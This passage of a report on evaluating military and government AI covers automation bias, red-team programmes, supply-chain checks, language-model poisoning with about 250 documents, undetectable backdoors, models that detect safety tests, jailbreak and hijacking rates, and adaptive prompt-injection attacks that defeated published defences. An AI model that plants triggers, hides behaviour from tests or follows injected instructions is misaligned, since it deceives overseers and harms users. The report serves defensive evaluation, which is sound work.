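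This design is strong because the researchers chose which suggestions would be wrong instead of waiting for a real product to make mistakes. However, the study tested radiologists, who may respond differently from drone operators, and its error rate of 12 in 40 is high. Rarer errors might be even harder to catch, because people would have more time to get used to correct advice.

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz, the former official who worked on the Pentagon's weapons directive, and Lauren Kahn had 9,000 adults in nine countries do a military task, identifying aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. They report that people who knew least about AI were slightly wary of it. Over-reliance appeared among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course for operators might therefore make over-reliance worse.

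The army could run a similar test with its 60 operators. Each would judge the same kinds of scene with a correct marker, a wrong marker or no marker, first at a normal pace and then in a hurry. The scenes without markers would show whether operators do better with the recogniser than alone. Testers should use ordinary operators, since the engineers who built the system already know where it fails. They should also record what operators do, because some may say they check every marker when they don't.

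An enemy can also exploit operators' distrust of the recogniser. It might use decoys to produce a hundred false markers, so that operators switch the recogniser off just before real tanks move. Testers can simulate this by sending a burst of false markers and measuring how long operators take to notice the next correct one. However, operators in such a test know that nobody will die if they make a mistake, and they may be watching for tricks.

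### Trials in the field

In an operational trial of the recogniser, a unit might have three hours to find and report an armoured company that is trying to hide. Testers can compare units with and without the recogniser on how many vehicles they report correctly, how long they take and how many civilian vehicles they report by mistake. The opposing force should choose its own methods, because a scripted force would use only the methods that the script's writer thought of.

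Live trials can begin before anyone fully trusts the AI, as long as a person can step in. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) reported that an AI agent had controlled a modified F-16 fighter in flight tests under human supervision. Such trials are expensive, so there may be only a few, all in one region and one season.

DARPA has run two programmes on deliberate attacks against military AI. The first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), announced in 2019, mainly produced shared tools for testing. These included a test platform called Armory, additions to an open-source library of attacks and defences, and a collection of about 1,000 photographs of printed patches in real scenes. DARPA passed the tools on to CDAO in 2024. The programme made it easier for different laboratories to run the same attacks and compare results, but it didn't produce a general guarantee of robustness for battlefield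 systems.

Its successor, SABER, moves the attacks into realistic settings. DARPA had concluded that laboratory experiments, where researchers control the data and can see inside the model, may not show how well attacks would work in real operations. DARPA's *SABER* describes the operational security risks of battlefield AI as "largely unknown". The programme is building a red team that combines physical tricks, attacks on AI models, computer intrusion and electronic warfare.

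The plan covers 24 months. After about four months of preparation, the red team spends nine months trying to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle, then nine more trying to make a drone fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) specifies that the red team must consider several sensors and will get different amounts of information about each system. Varying the information should show how much an attack depends on inside knowledge.

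Bastian, who manages SABER, scores the red team with the formula R = 1 / (aP + bT + cC). P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, each adjusted to a common scale, and the weights a, b and c add up to 1. If the weights are equal and T and C are both 0.5, an attack that halves the vehicle's speed scores 2, and one that stops it scores 3. The red team aims to raise its score by up to 40% above the baseline within each nine-month exercise.

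Including cost is useful because more enemies can afford a cheap attack. But the score can also rise just because an attack becomes cheaper, so readers should ask for the three parts separately. The formula also seems wrong for the drone. Bastian's slides divide the mission failure rate under attack by the normal success rate, so a more effective attack would lower the red team's score. Using the success rate under attack instead of the failure rate would correct this.

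No SABER results appear to be public. The latest public news of the program is a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems. *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) reported the contract in February. If the 24 months began around then, the exercises with the ground vehicle would end in about March 2027. Many results may stay secret, since a list of attacks that work would help an enemy.

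### Choosing tests when nobody can run them all

The Pentagon published two guidebooks for developmental testers in 2025, one in February on systems that contain AI and one in September on autonomous systems. Both recommend choosing tests carefully rather than trying to test everything, using simulation to cover more situations, and limiting what a system may do once it is in service.

A team can learn much more from a few flights by choosing the conditions carefully. If it has time for only five of the 16 combinations of camouflage, dust, jamming and planted patterns, it could fly once in clear conditions and four times with three of the four difficulties present, leaving out a different one each time, instead of testing each difficulty alone. Those five flights cover every combination of presence and absence for any two difficulties. With ten difficulties there are 1,024 combinations, but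 six well-chosen flights can still cover every pair in this way.

When a flight with three difficulties goes badly, however, testers need further flights to find out which one was responsible, and they may miss a failure that occurs only when all four are present. A single flight also gives little evidence of how often a failure occurs. Testers can then use their remaining time to test the conditions in which an error would do most harm or the training data are sparse. For the recogniser, those conditions might include refugees' lorries on a dusty road.

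Simulation comes in three forms, which testers often mix. In live testing, real people use real equipment. In virtual testing, real people operate simulated equipment, and in constructive testing the people are simulated too. An army with two real drones could add 20 simulated ones to the same exercise. Software can also search a simulation for failures by changing the sun's angle, the altitude and the amount of dust a little at a time until the recogniser fails. According to *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on civilian research that armed forces could use, engineers have used such searches to test vehicle braking and could use them to test drones that identify targets.

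A failure in simulation suggests a real weakness, but testers can confirm it only by reproducing it outdoors. A success in simulation is even weaker evidence. If developers trained the recogniser on pictures from the same simulator, it will recognise the simulated tanks unusually well. Testers should check the simulator against several real flights before relying on it.

The third approach is to enforce limits while the system operates. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists this method as runtime assurance. In a typical design, a simple program monitors a complex one and takes over if the complex one is about to break a rule. The simple program is small enough for engineers to test thoroughly. On the drone, it could turn the aircraft back at a boundary regardless of the main software's commands. It could also hold back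 a marker if a "tank" seemed to be moving at 200 kilometres an hour, or if the picture was much darker than any in the training data.

Such limits work best for things that simple software can measure, like position, speed and brightness. A simple program cannot check whether a vehicle is a tank, which is why the drone needs the recogniser. The limits can also cause failures. For example, an enemy who learns that the drone turns back when it loses its navigation signal can easily force it back by blocking that signal.

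Testers can gather this evidence into an assurance case, a structured argument in which each claim about the system rests on specific results. The claim that the recogniser works in dust, for example, might rest on 12 flights and 3,000 pictures. If someone later finds that the pictures came from the training data, everyone can see which claims they no longer support.

### Language models that advise commanders

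Suppose a headquarters uses a language model that reads field reports and proposes targets. None of the Pentagon's main test documents fully covers it. Manual 5000.101 excludes generative AI, the February guidebook defers it to later editions, and the September guidebook excludes decision aids that do not act physically. SABER tests AI that classifies what its sensors detect. Bastian said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that industry is concentrating on attacks against language models, not on the older kinds of machine learning in battlefield systems. Both efforts could easily miss a language model used in a weapons headquarters.

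Much of the general approach still applies. Testers need reports that the developer has never seen, and they need to test the model with its real data feeds and users. A trial should compare staff who have the model with staff who don't. An experiment like Dratsch's would work too, with deliberately wrong proposals among the right ones. Over-reliance may be worse here, because nobody can check a proposal that rests on 300 reports as quickly as an operator can compare a label with a picture.

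Scoring a model's plans is harder than scoring whether it has correctly identified a tank, because several plans may be reasonable and experts may disagree about which is best. The February guidebook mentions metamorphic testing, which avoids some of this difficulty by checking how the output changes when the input changes, so experts do not need to agree on the best plan. Testers could give the model the same reports in a different order, which should not alter its proposals. They could also prepare 100 pairs of report bundles, with each pair identical except for one false report, and count how often that report changes the proposed target.

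Guarantees that a model will withstand small changes to its input work poorly for text. Adding the word "not" to a report reverses its meaning, while a complete rewrite may preserve it, so how much the text changes is a poor measure of whether the model's answer should change. An attacker who writes a report also has no reason to keep it similar to an existing one.

The gap between laboratory and field may also be smaller for language models. A printed patch loses colour and detail on its way to the camera, which is one reason why patches that work on a computer often fail outdoors. A false report normally reaches the language model word for word, so attacks that succeed in the laboratory may work almost as well in a headquarters if the attacker can get the text into the right feed. Whether the attacker can do so depends partly on the security of the surrounding command network.

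Limits enforced during operation carry over better to the field. Ordinary software could block any proposed target unless two separate sources had reported it within the past hour. An enemy would then have to corrupt both sources, and engineers could test the rule without understanding how the language model works.

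## Checking suppliers, components and the surrounding network

Assessors have to check the software around the model, the people who can reach it and the companies that supply it. A language model that proposes targets might ignore every false report that testers feed it, but an intruder on the command network could still change the target list after the model has written it. In the invented ministry, if the supplier's support staff can open every mailbox, a thief needs only one of their passwords to do the same, however well the assistant resists hidden instructions.

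### The US Army's command network

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the US Army's new network for connecting soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with Microsoft, the data analytics firm Palantir and several smaller companies, and said it had a version working in a field test eight weeks later. In an internal memo about the prototype's security on 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising it, wrote, "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," and added that the Army could not verify the software.

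Stone (2025) reports in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* that any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of clearance or duties. The system kept no log of what users did, so the Army would have struggled to spot a spy among them or to work out later what the spy had taken. It also ran outside companies' applications that the Army had never assessed. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed to be assessed. Because an enemy might gain lasting access undetected, Chiulli wanted the Army to treat the platform as "very high risk". Pomerleau, in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, also quotes the memo's complaint about "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without oversight.

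None of these problems was in an AI model, and a successful exercise would not have exposed them. Later that month Anduril advertised a live-fire exercise in which soldiers used the new software for 26 howitzer missions and worked much faster than a crew with older equipment. The software may well have been that good, but a network can be very fast even if it lets every user see everything.

Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Even if that is true, Chiulli was judging the assembled system, where a sound component can still show a file to the wrong person. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo was part of a process that helped with "triaging cybersecurity vulnerabilities", according to BNN Bloomberg's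 *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*. Garciga told Stone that engineers had fixed many of the problems within days or weeks, and that probably only one application still had some.

In June 2026 the Army moved the network from prototyping to delivery after trials with two divisions. It put Anduril in charge of the shared data layer, with Palantir as a partner, according to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026). DefenseScoop (2026) reported that Lockheed Martin had been testing a parallel system.

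The case is good evidence for examining security early. Chiulli examined the network while it was still a prototype, when changing the access rules meant some weeks of engineering and no unit yet depended on it. The case is weak evidence about how secure the network is now, because neither the Army nor the companies appear to have published a retest. The flaw counts also don't measure how many flaws an attacker could have used. The public learned of the memo only because journalists obtained it, so outsiders can't tell whether other prototypes were any more secure.

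### Six checks, in order

The first check is an inventory of the product's components, known to software engineers as a software bill of materials, which lists the version and maker of each. For an AI product, it should also list the underlying model, any later training, the data sets, the add-ons and the outside services it contacts. The ministry's assistant might carry one company's name but contain another company's model, a search program, a tool that converts attachments into text, and two add-ons. The converter deserves attention because it opens files from strangers.

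Suppliers may not know everything in their own products. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the House select committee on China, found that American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models, meaning models whose internal numbers anyone can download, and that much of this use is hard to track. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and sell it inside another product. Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, and that equipment is easier for inspectors to find than a renamed model inside another product.

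The army should also ask where the model and its data came from. For its vehicle recogniser, that means asking who took the training photographs, who labelled them, where they were stored and who could have changed them. A language model's training data may include the output of other models. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models to train their own. A supplier that broke another company's terms of use to get its training data is unlikely to list that data in a tender.

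The third check is the integrity of the model files. Some file formats can carry program code that runs when someone loads the model, so a buyer should insist on a format that stores only numbers. The supplier can also publish a hash, a short code computed from the whole file that changes if the file does. The ministry recomputes the hash on delivery and each time the model starts. A match shows that nobody altered the file after it left the supplier, but it may already have been bad by then. A ministry that rents a model has no file to check. The best it can do is ask the service the same few hundred questions every week and look for changes in the answers.

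The fourth check covers access and logging, and the Army's experience suggests a simple test. The assessor creates an account with the lowest clearance, tries to open a secret file, and checks whether the log recorded the attempt. An AI assistant should work with the permissions of the clerk who is using it, because an assistant with wider permissions can fetch files that the clerk may not see. The log should record what the model read and which tools it used, and the people it covers should not be able to edit it. An organisation that runs a downloaded model on its own computers can keep its data on site, but it has to provide these controls itself, as eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out.

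Fifth, assessors should find out what access the supplier keeps after delivery. Support staff may be able to log in remotely, and updates add code that the customer has not examined. In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, a company that makes network management software. Up to 18,000 customers, including US federal agencies, installed it. The update carried the company's genuine digital signature, so it would have passed an integrity check. The ministry can reduce these risks by opening a support account only when it needs help, recording the session, and trying each update on a separate copy of the system first.

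The last check is whether the supplier can disable or alter the system. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after press reports that the unit was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Many people would applaud that decision, but any armed force that rents its software should know that its supplier could do the same. Congress has worried about this risk in missile defence, and section 1654 of the 2026 defence act forbids the Pentagon to buy missile interception as a subscription, according to Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*. The ban does not cover other targeting software, and Toh notes that Palantir owns the Maven Smart System, which analyses drone and satellite images, and licenses it to the Army.

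Assessors can test this dependence by cutting the connection to the supplier for a day and recording what stops. A contract can then require the supplier to give notice before a shutdown and to let the buyer stay on an old version for a time. Section 1513 of the same act will eventually impose security requirements on the Pentagon's AI contractors, but a small ministry has to negotiate its own.

### How little poisoned data is enough

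*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly and colleagues, 2025) tested the earlier assumption that an attacker must control some percentage of a language model's training text to poison it, which would make large models very hard to poison. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). To try to make the finished models produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared, they added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each document contained the beginning of an ordinary text, the trigger phrase and then random words.

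One hundred poisoned documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked at every model size. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but it was still vulnerable. The 250 documents made up about 420,000 of its 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. If the attack had required 1%, the attacker would have had to write about 6,000 times as much.

One person could put 250 pages on the web in a few weeks, but would also have to get them into the developer's training data and past its filters. Gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant and does limited harm. The experiment doesn't show whether 250 documents could teach a model to leak files, or whether the same number would be enough for the much larger models a ministry would rent. Developers also train their models further before selling them, which may weaken the effect.

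Inspecting a finished model may not reveal such tampering, for the same reason that testers could miss the yellow squares on the tanks. If the trigger is three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possibilities, and a tester who tried 1,000 a second would need about 32 years. Reading the model's internal numbers doesn't help much, since nobody can yet look at billions of them and list everything the model will do. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest developer can plant a trigger that no tester with realistic computing power could find by querying the model. For some simple kinds of model, the tester could not find it even by reading all the internal numbers.

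Researchers have detected some planted triggers from patterns in a model's internal activity, but they had usually planted those triggers themselves and knew roughly what to look for. Some models can also detect when they are being tested. The firm Neo Research found this in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026), and American models do it too. A buyer gets more protection from good records of the training data and from permission limits that hold even if the model is unsafe.

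### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

On 30 September 2025 CAISI, the US government's model testing centre, published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 sets of test tasks, some public and some private (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). In simulated tasks much like those in CAISI's earlier hijacking experiments, agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow an attacker's instructions than agents running on leading American models. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

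The hijacking result matters more to the hypothetical ministry because any stranger can attempt a hijacking, while a jailbreak requires a user who wants to misuse the assistant.

One criticism of the evaluation concerns its politics. The President's AI Action Plan had ordered CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and CAISI also has the job of helping American companies lead. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", but tests of one company's models can't show that about foreign AI in general. The results may be sound, though a buyer in a third country would reasonably want another laboratory to repeat the tests.

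The other criticism is about how the tests were set up. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explains that CAISI downloaded DeepSeek's models and ran them on computers it controlled. The results may therefore not apply to DeepSeek's own online service. In its later work, CAISI tested security with the American suppliers' filters switched on and the Chinese models without any added filters. That is a fair comparison for a ministry choosing between renting an American service and running a Chinese model by itself, but it doesn't show how much of the difference in security comes from the models themselves.

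CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gave a rather different picture in July. CAISI put GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), in a simulated office and planted hostile text in e-mails, calendar entries and documents, with four tasks for the attacker. For each combination, it chose the best of 31 public attacks using one set of scenarios, then tested on another set. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI also used an automated red team that kept improving its attacks, but this test covered only one attacker's task and one entry point. In it, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones.

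Less than a year after the DeepSeek results, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 blocked every public attack that CAISI tried on it. A model's country of origin is a poor guide to how easily outsiders can hijack it, so a buyer needs results for the particular model. GLM-5.2 did less well at resisting misuse. It refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but none of the ten practical tasks in building software attacks that CAISI gave it. CAISI adds that anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards anyway.

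The other evaluations of 2026 mostly concern hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by UK AISI, put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind the best closed models. UK AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in a simulated company network with a 32-step route to full control (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the route once in ten attempts. GLM-5.2 averaged step 11, and the best American models 28.5. The network had no defenders and models were not penalised for setting off alarms, so these results probably overstate what the models could do to a well-run ministry.

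The institutes called this assessment preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run. Their figures also show that a score can depend on the details of a test. The institutes scored GLM-5.2 at 24% on a set of 41 tasks in attacking browser software, whereas CAISI had reported 21.4% on the same set two weeks earlier.

In September CAISI called Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations so far. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, so this result also needs repeating by someone else. The assessment of Kimi K3 shows how dangerous the model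 would be in an attacker's hands, but it contains no hijacking results, so a buyer cannot learn from it how easily an attacker could take control of the ministry's copy.

### The purchase ban in section 1532

Section 1532 of the 2026 defence act bans the Pentagon from using AI from DeepSeek and its backer High Flyer, as well as AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service. The secretary of defense may grant waivers case by case, for research, training and evaluation or for national security work such as counterterrorism. A separate section requires guidelines for removing DeepSeek from the intelligence agencies' systems.

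The ban applies however well a model performs in tests. Tests can't find a well-hidden trigger, so it makes sense to consider who had the opportunity and the motive to plant one. But the ban depends on a good inventory. Without one, a programme office can comply in good faith and still buy an American product with a renamed Chinese model inside. The ban also doesn't protect an American model from 250 poisoned web pages, which an enemy can publish anywhere.

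### Relying on a supplier's own safety report

Suppliers of advanced models now publish long reports on the risks of their products. These contain evidence that nobody else has, but the company chooses what to include. Outside review helps if the reviewer sees more than the public does. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), for example, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, received the unredacted report on Claude Opus 4.6 and other material. It assessed whether Anthropic had given enough information and reasoned carefully, and what Anthropic had removed from the public version. METR found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved it in places.

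METR was more critical in October 2026, when it reviewed a report in which Anthropic claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing their own aims. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards would stop them. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

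A ministry that read only Anthropic's conclusion and METR's agreement with it would miss most of this. If the risk is low because the models are limited, the conclusion stops applying when a more capable model arrives, possibly before the ministry has finished its purchase. The report also concerns catastrophes and offers little evidence on whether an assistant will leak mail to a stranger. A supplier's report is most useful for the faults the supplier admits, since it has no reason to invent them, and for working out which tests the buyer still has to run. A reviewer who has seen the unpublished parts needs to support any favourable findings.

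### Huawei equipment in Britain

Britain once went much further in examining Huawei, a supplier it did not trust. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury in 2010 to inspect the company's equipment for British telephone networks. Huawei paid for it, but the staff had British security clearances, and from 2014 an oversight board with a government chair reported on its work. The centre's engineers could read Huawei's source code, which most buyers of AI are unlikely to get from their suppliers.

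The evaluators still had trouble establishing that the code they read was the code running in the networks, because Huawei did not build its software in a repeatable way. In its 2019 report, the oversight board described one product that contained 70 full copies of four versions of the encryption software OpenSSL, some very old. Anyone fixing a flaw in OpenSSL would have had to find every copy. The board could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the risks in the long term. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects, but the careless engineering the evaluators found leaves openings for any attacker.

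In July 2020 the British government banned the purchase of new Huawei equipment for 5G mobile networks from the end of that year, and told operators to remove what they had by the end of 2027. Britain had learned a great deal about the quality of Huawei's software from ten years of inspections, but the government acted mainly because new US sanctions had cut Huawei off from the chips it relied on. Huawei would have had to redesign its products with unfamiliar parts, and the British evaluators no longer expected to be able to vouch for them. An AI supplier can also lose access to chips, change owners or come under new laws, and evaluators can't predict any of these changes by testing its model.

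### Hackers against American weapons

In October 2018 the Government Accountability Office reviewed five years of cyber tests on American weapons in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*. Testers had found serious vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapon systems under development that they examined, often with simple tools. One two-person team got into a system within an hour and had full control within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, and a third made operators' screens display a message to insert two quarters to continue playing. Some programme officials dismissed the results as unrealistic and believed their systems were secure. The auditors warned that the tests had probably found only a fraction of the vulnerabilities, because testers had limited time and did not try everything an enemy might.

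When the auditors returned to the subject in 2021, they found that programmes had more access to experts, tested more and had better guidance. But three of the five contracts they examined had contained no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon awarded them, and a contractor has little reason to build in protection that nobody has asked for. Four years later, the Army's memo described a new network without basic access controls. The old problems had evidently persisted, although this time an official caught them in a prototype.

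The Pentagon's 2026 manual on cyber developmental testing took effect on 25 February. *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* (Jamison, 2026) reports that it tells programmes to plan and pay for cyber testing from early research through to updates in the field, so that vulnerabilities are found early, and gives more attention to supply chain risk. The results are supposed to inform decisions on production and fielding as well as authorisation. Whether this makes weapons safer will depend on what programmes do with the results. In one case from the 2018 review, a programme had corrected only one of the 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier test. A new test plan could sensibly begin by checking whether earlier findings have been fixed.

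## Working out what the test results show

Suppose the invented ministry restricts its assistant's permissions and has its red team attack again. Of the red team's 300 hostile messages, 6 cause a leak, so the attack success rate is 2%. The official wants to know how often messages from strangers will cause leaks next year. Estimating that from the red team's results takes some arithmetic and several assumptions that arithmetic can't check.

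### How much a count can support

If the testers sent another 300 messages of the same kind, chance alone could change the count. They can allow for this by calculating which true rates could plausibly produce 6 leaks. At a true rate of 0.7%, 6 or more leaks would occur only about 2.5% of the time, and at 4.3%, 6 or fewer would be equally rare. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in at least 95% of tests, if the attacks are independent and of the same kind. An official who reads "2%" should therefore allow for a true rate twice as high.

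If none of the 300 messages causes a leak, the true rate may still be about 1%. At that rate, all 300 would fail about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). As a rule of thumb, when none of n attacks succeeds, the rate could be as high as 3 divided by n. To claim a rate below 0.1%, the ministry would need about 3,000 attacks without a leak.

Field trials usually provide far less data. If the hypothetical vehicle recogniser finds 19 of 20 hidden vehicles, its measured detection rate is 95%, but the confidence interval runs from about 75% to nearly 100%.

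Comparing two versions takes more attacks than most people expect. Suppose the ministry adds a filter, and the number of successful attacks falls from 6 in 300 to 2 in 300. Even if the filter did nothing, chance would produce a difference at least this big more than a quarter of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall in the success rate from 2% to 1%, the ministry would need about 2,300 attacks on each version.

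The number of different attacks also matters. Suppose the testers wrote only 30 messages, sent each one ten times because the assistant's answers vary, and found that one message caused all 6 leaks. The ministry has found one working message in 30, and the interval for the share of such messages that can cause a leak runs from about 0.1% to 17%. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* makes the same distinction between performance on a fixed set of questions and on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly on the fixed set even when the evidence doesn't show a difference in the wider population. The ministry would learn more about its 30 messages by repeating them, but very little about other messages.

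### When an attacker tries again

If each attempt independently had a 2% chance of success, an attacker who made fifty attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, since the chance of all fifty failing would be 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%.

Real attempts are not independent, partly because some attacks are much better than others. A 2% rate could mean that every message works one time in fifty, or that 2% of messages always work and the rest never do. In the second case, an attacker who sends the same message fifty times still has only a 2% chance. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, which fall between these extremes. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Independent attempts would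 have given about 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred, so some targets were evidently much harder to attack than others.

Attackers also learn from their failures, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. The sender of the parking enquiry gets little feedback from the ministry, but could rent the same assistant and practise on it. The 64% is therefore more useful as a warning about small success rates than as a forecast.

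A comparison between tests can also mislead if they allow different numbers of attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which one jailbreak method appeared to succeed 89% of the time and another only 31%. The first method was tried 392 times on each harmful request and needed to work only once, whereas the second was tried once. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries. When Chouldechova's team sent harmful requests without any jailbreak to an older Llama model fifty times each, with its randomness turned up, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once.

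### Errors in the grading

Many testers use a second AI model to grade each attack as a success or failure from the logs. Suppose the ministry's grader recognises 90% of real leaks but also marks 3% of failed attacks as leaks. If 2% of attacks actually cause a leak, the measured rate will average 0.90 × 2% + 0.03 × 98%, or about 4.7%. This is more than double the true rate because failed attacks are so common that even a small error rate among them adds many false leaks.

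A grader can also make two equally secure systems look different. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks really succeed half the time against both systems, and the grader is right 80% of the time on both. But the grader makes different kinds of mistake on each, so the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. They recommend reporting the grader's errors separately for each system. The ministry would need people to regrade a random sample of the attacks marked as failures, as well as all those marked as leaks.

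### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose strangers send the ministry 20 hostile messages a day among its 200,000 outside messages. A filter catches 18 of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless messages. But 0.1% of 200,000 is 200, so the security staff receive about 218 alarms a day, of which about 8% are real. The share depends heavily on how many attacks arrive, even if the filter is equally good each time:

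| Hostile messages a day | Caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 200 | 0.9% |
| 20 | 18 | 200 | 8% |
| 200 | 180 | 200 | 47% |

If staff need two minutes to check each alarm, checking 218 alarms a day takes more than seven hours. Staff may start dismissing alarms without reading them, and the filter's 90% detection rate would then overstate the protection it gives.

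The recogniser has the same problem. Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass under the drone and 50 are hostile. If the recogniser detects 95% of hostile vehicles and wrongly marks 5% of civilian ones, it marks 47.5 of each on average, so half its alerts are wrong. On a test range with 500 hostile and 500 civilian vehicles, 95% of its alerts would have been right. Even if the army measured the recogniser accurately in the trial, it could badly overestimate how often a marker on the map is a hostile vehicle.

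Engineers can make the recogniser more cautious, but it will then miss more hostile vehicles. If a stricter setting cuts the false alarm rate to 1% and the detection rate to 80%, about 81% of alerts will be right, but the recogniser will miss 10 hostile vehicles instead of 2 or 3. Which setting is better depends on what commanders do with the markers.

### Defences that failed against adaptive attackers

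*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives three conditions for using a test to predict how a system will behave in service. The test must be large enough to distinguish a real difference from chance, its inputs must resemble those in real use, and the system's resistance must extend to attacks that were not in the test. Larger samples help only with the first condition.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed how badly the third can fail. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, retested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, most with reported attack success rates near zero. The original tests had mainly used fixed lists of attacks, or automated attacks that weren't designed for the defence being tested. The researchers instead chose the attack they thought most likely to break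 each defence. In the automated attacks, a program wrote a hostile text, tried it, scored the result and used the score to write a better one. The team also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers.

The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. One defence, called prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the outside text to keep the model on that task. Fixed attacks got past it as little as 1% of the time, and adaptive ones more than 95%. Some of the adaptive attacks presented the attacker's task as a step the assistant had to complete before doing the user's. Against a model specially trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Three of four filters failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time. On a selected set of scenarios, automated search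 succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers together succeeded in every scenario.

These attackers had plenty of computing power and, when attacking filters, could see the filter's suspicion score for each attempt. An ordinary criminal would usually have less computing power and less information about the filter, so the rates don't predict how often such a criminal would get through. They do show that the original near-zero rates were evidence only about old attacks. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can never prove a defence robust, and that testers can at most try hard to break it and fail.

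### What later tests found

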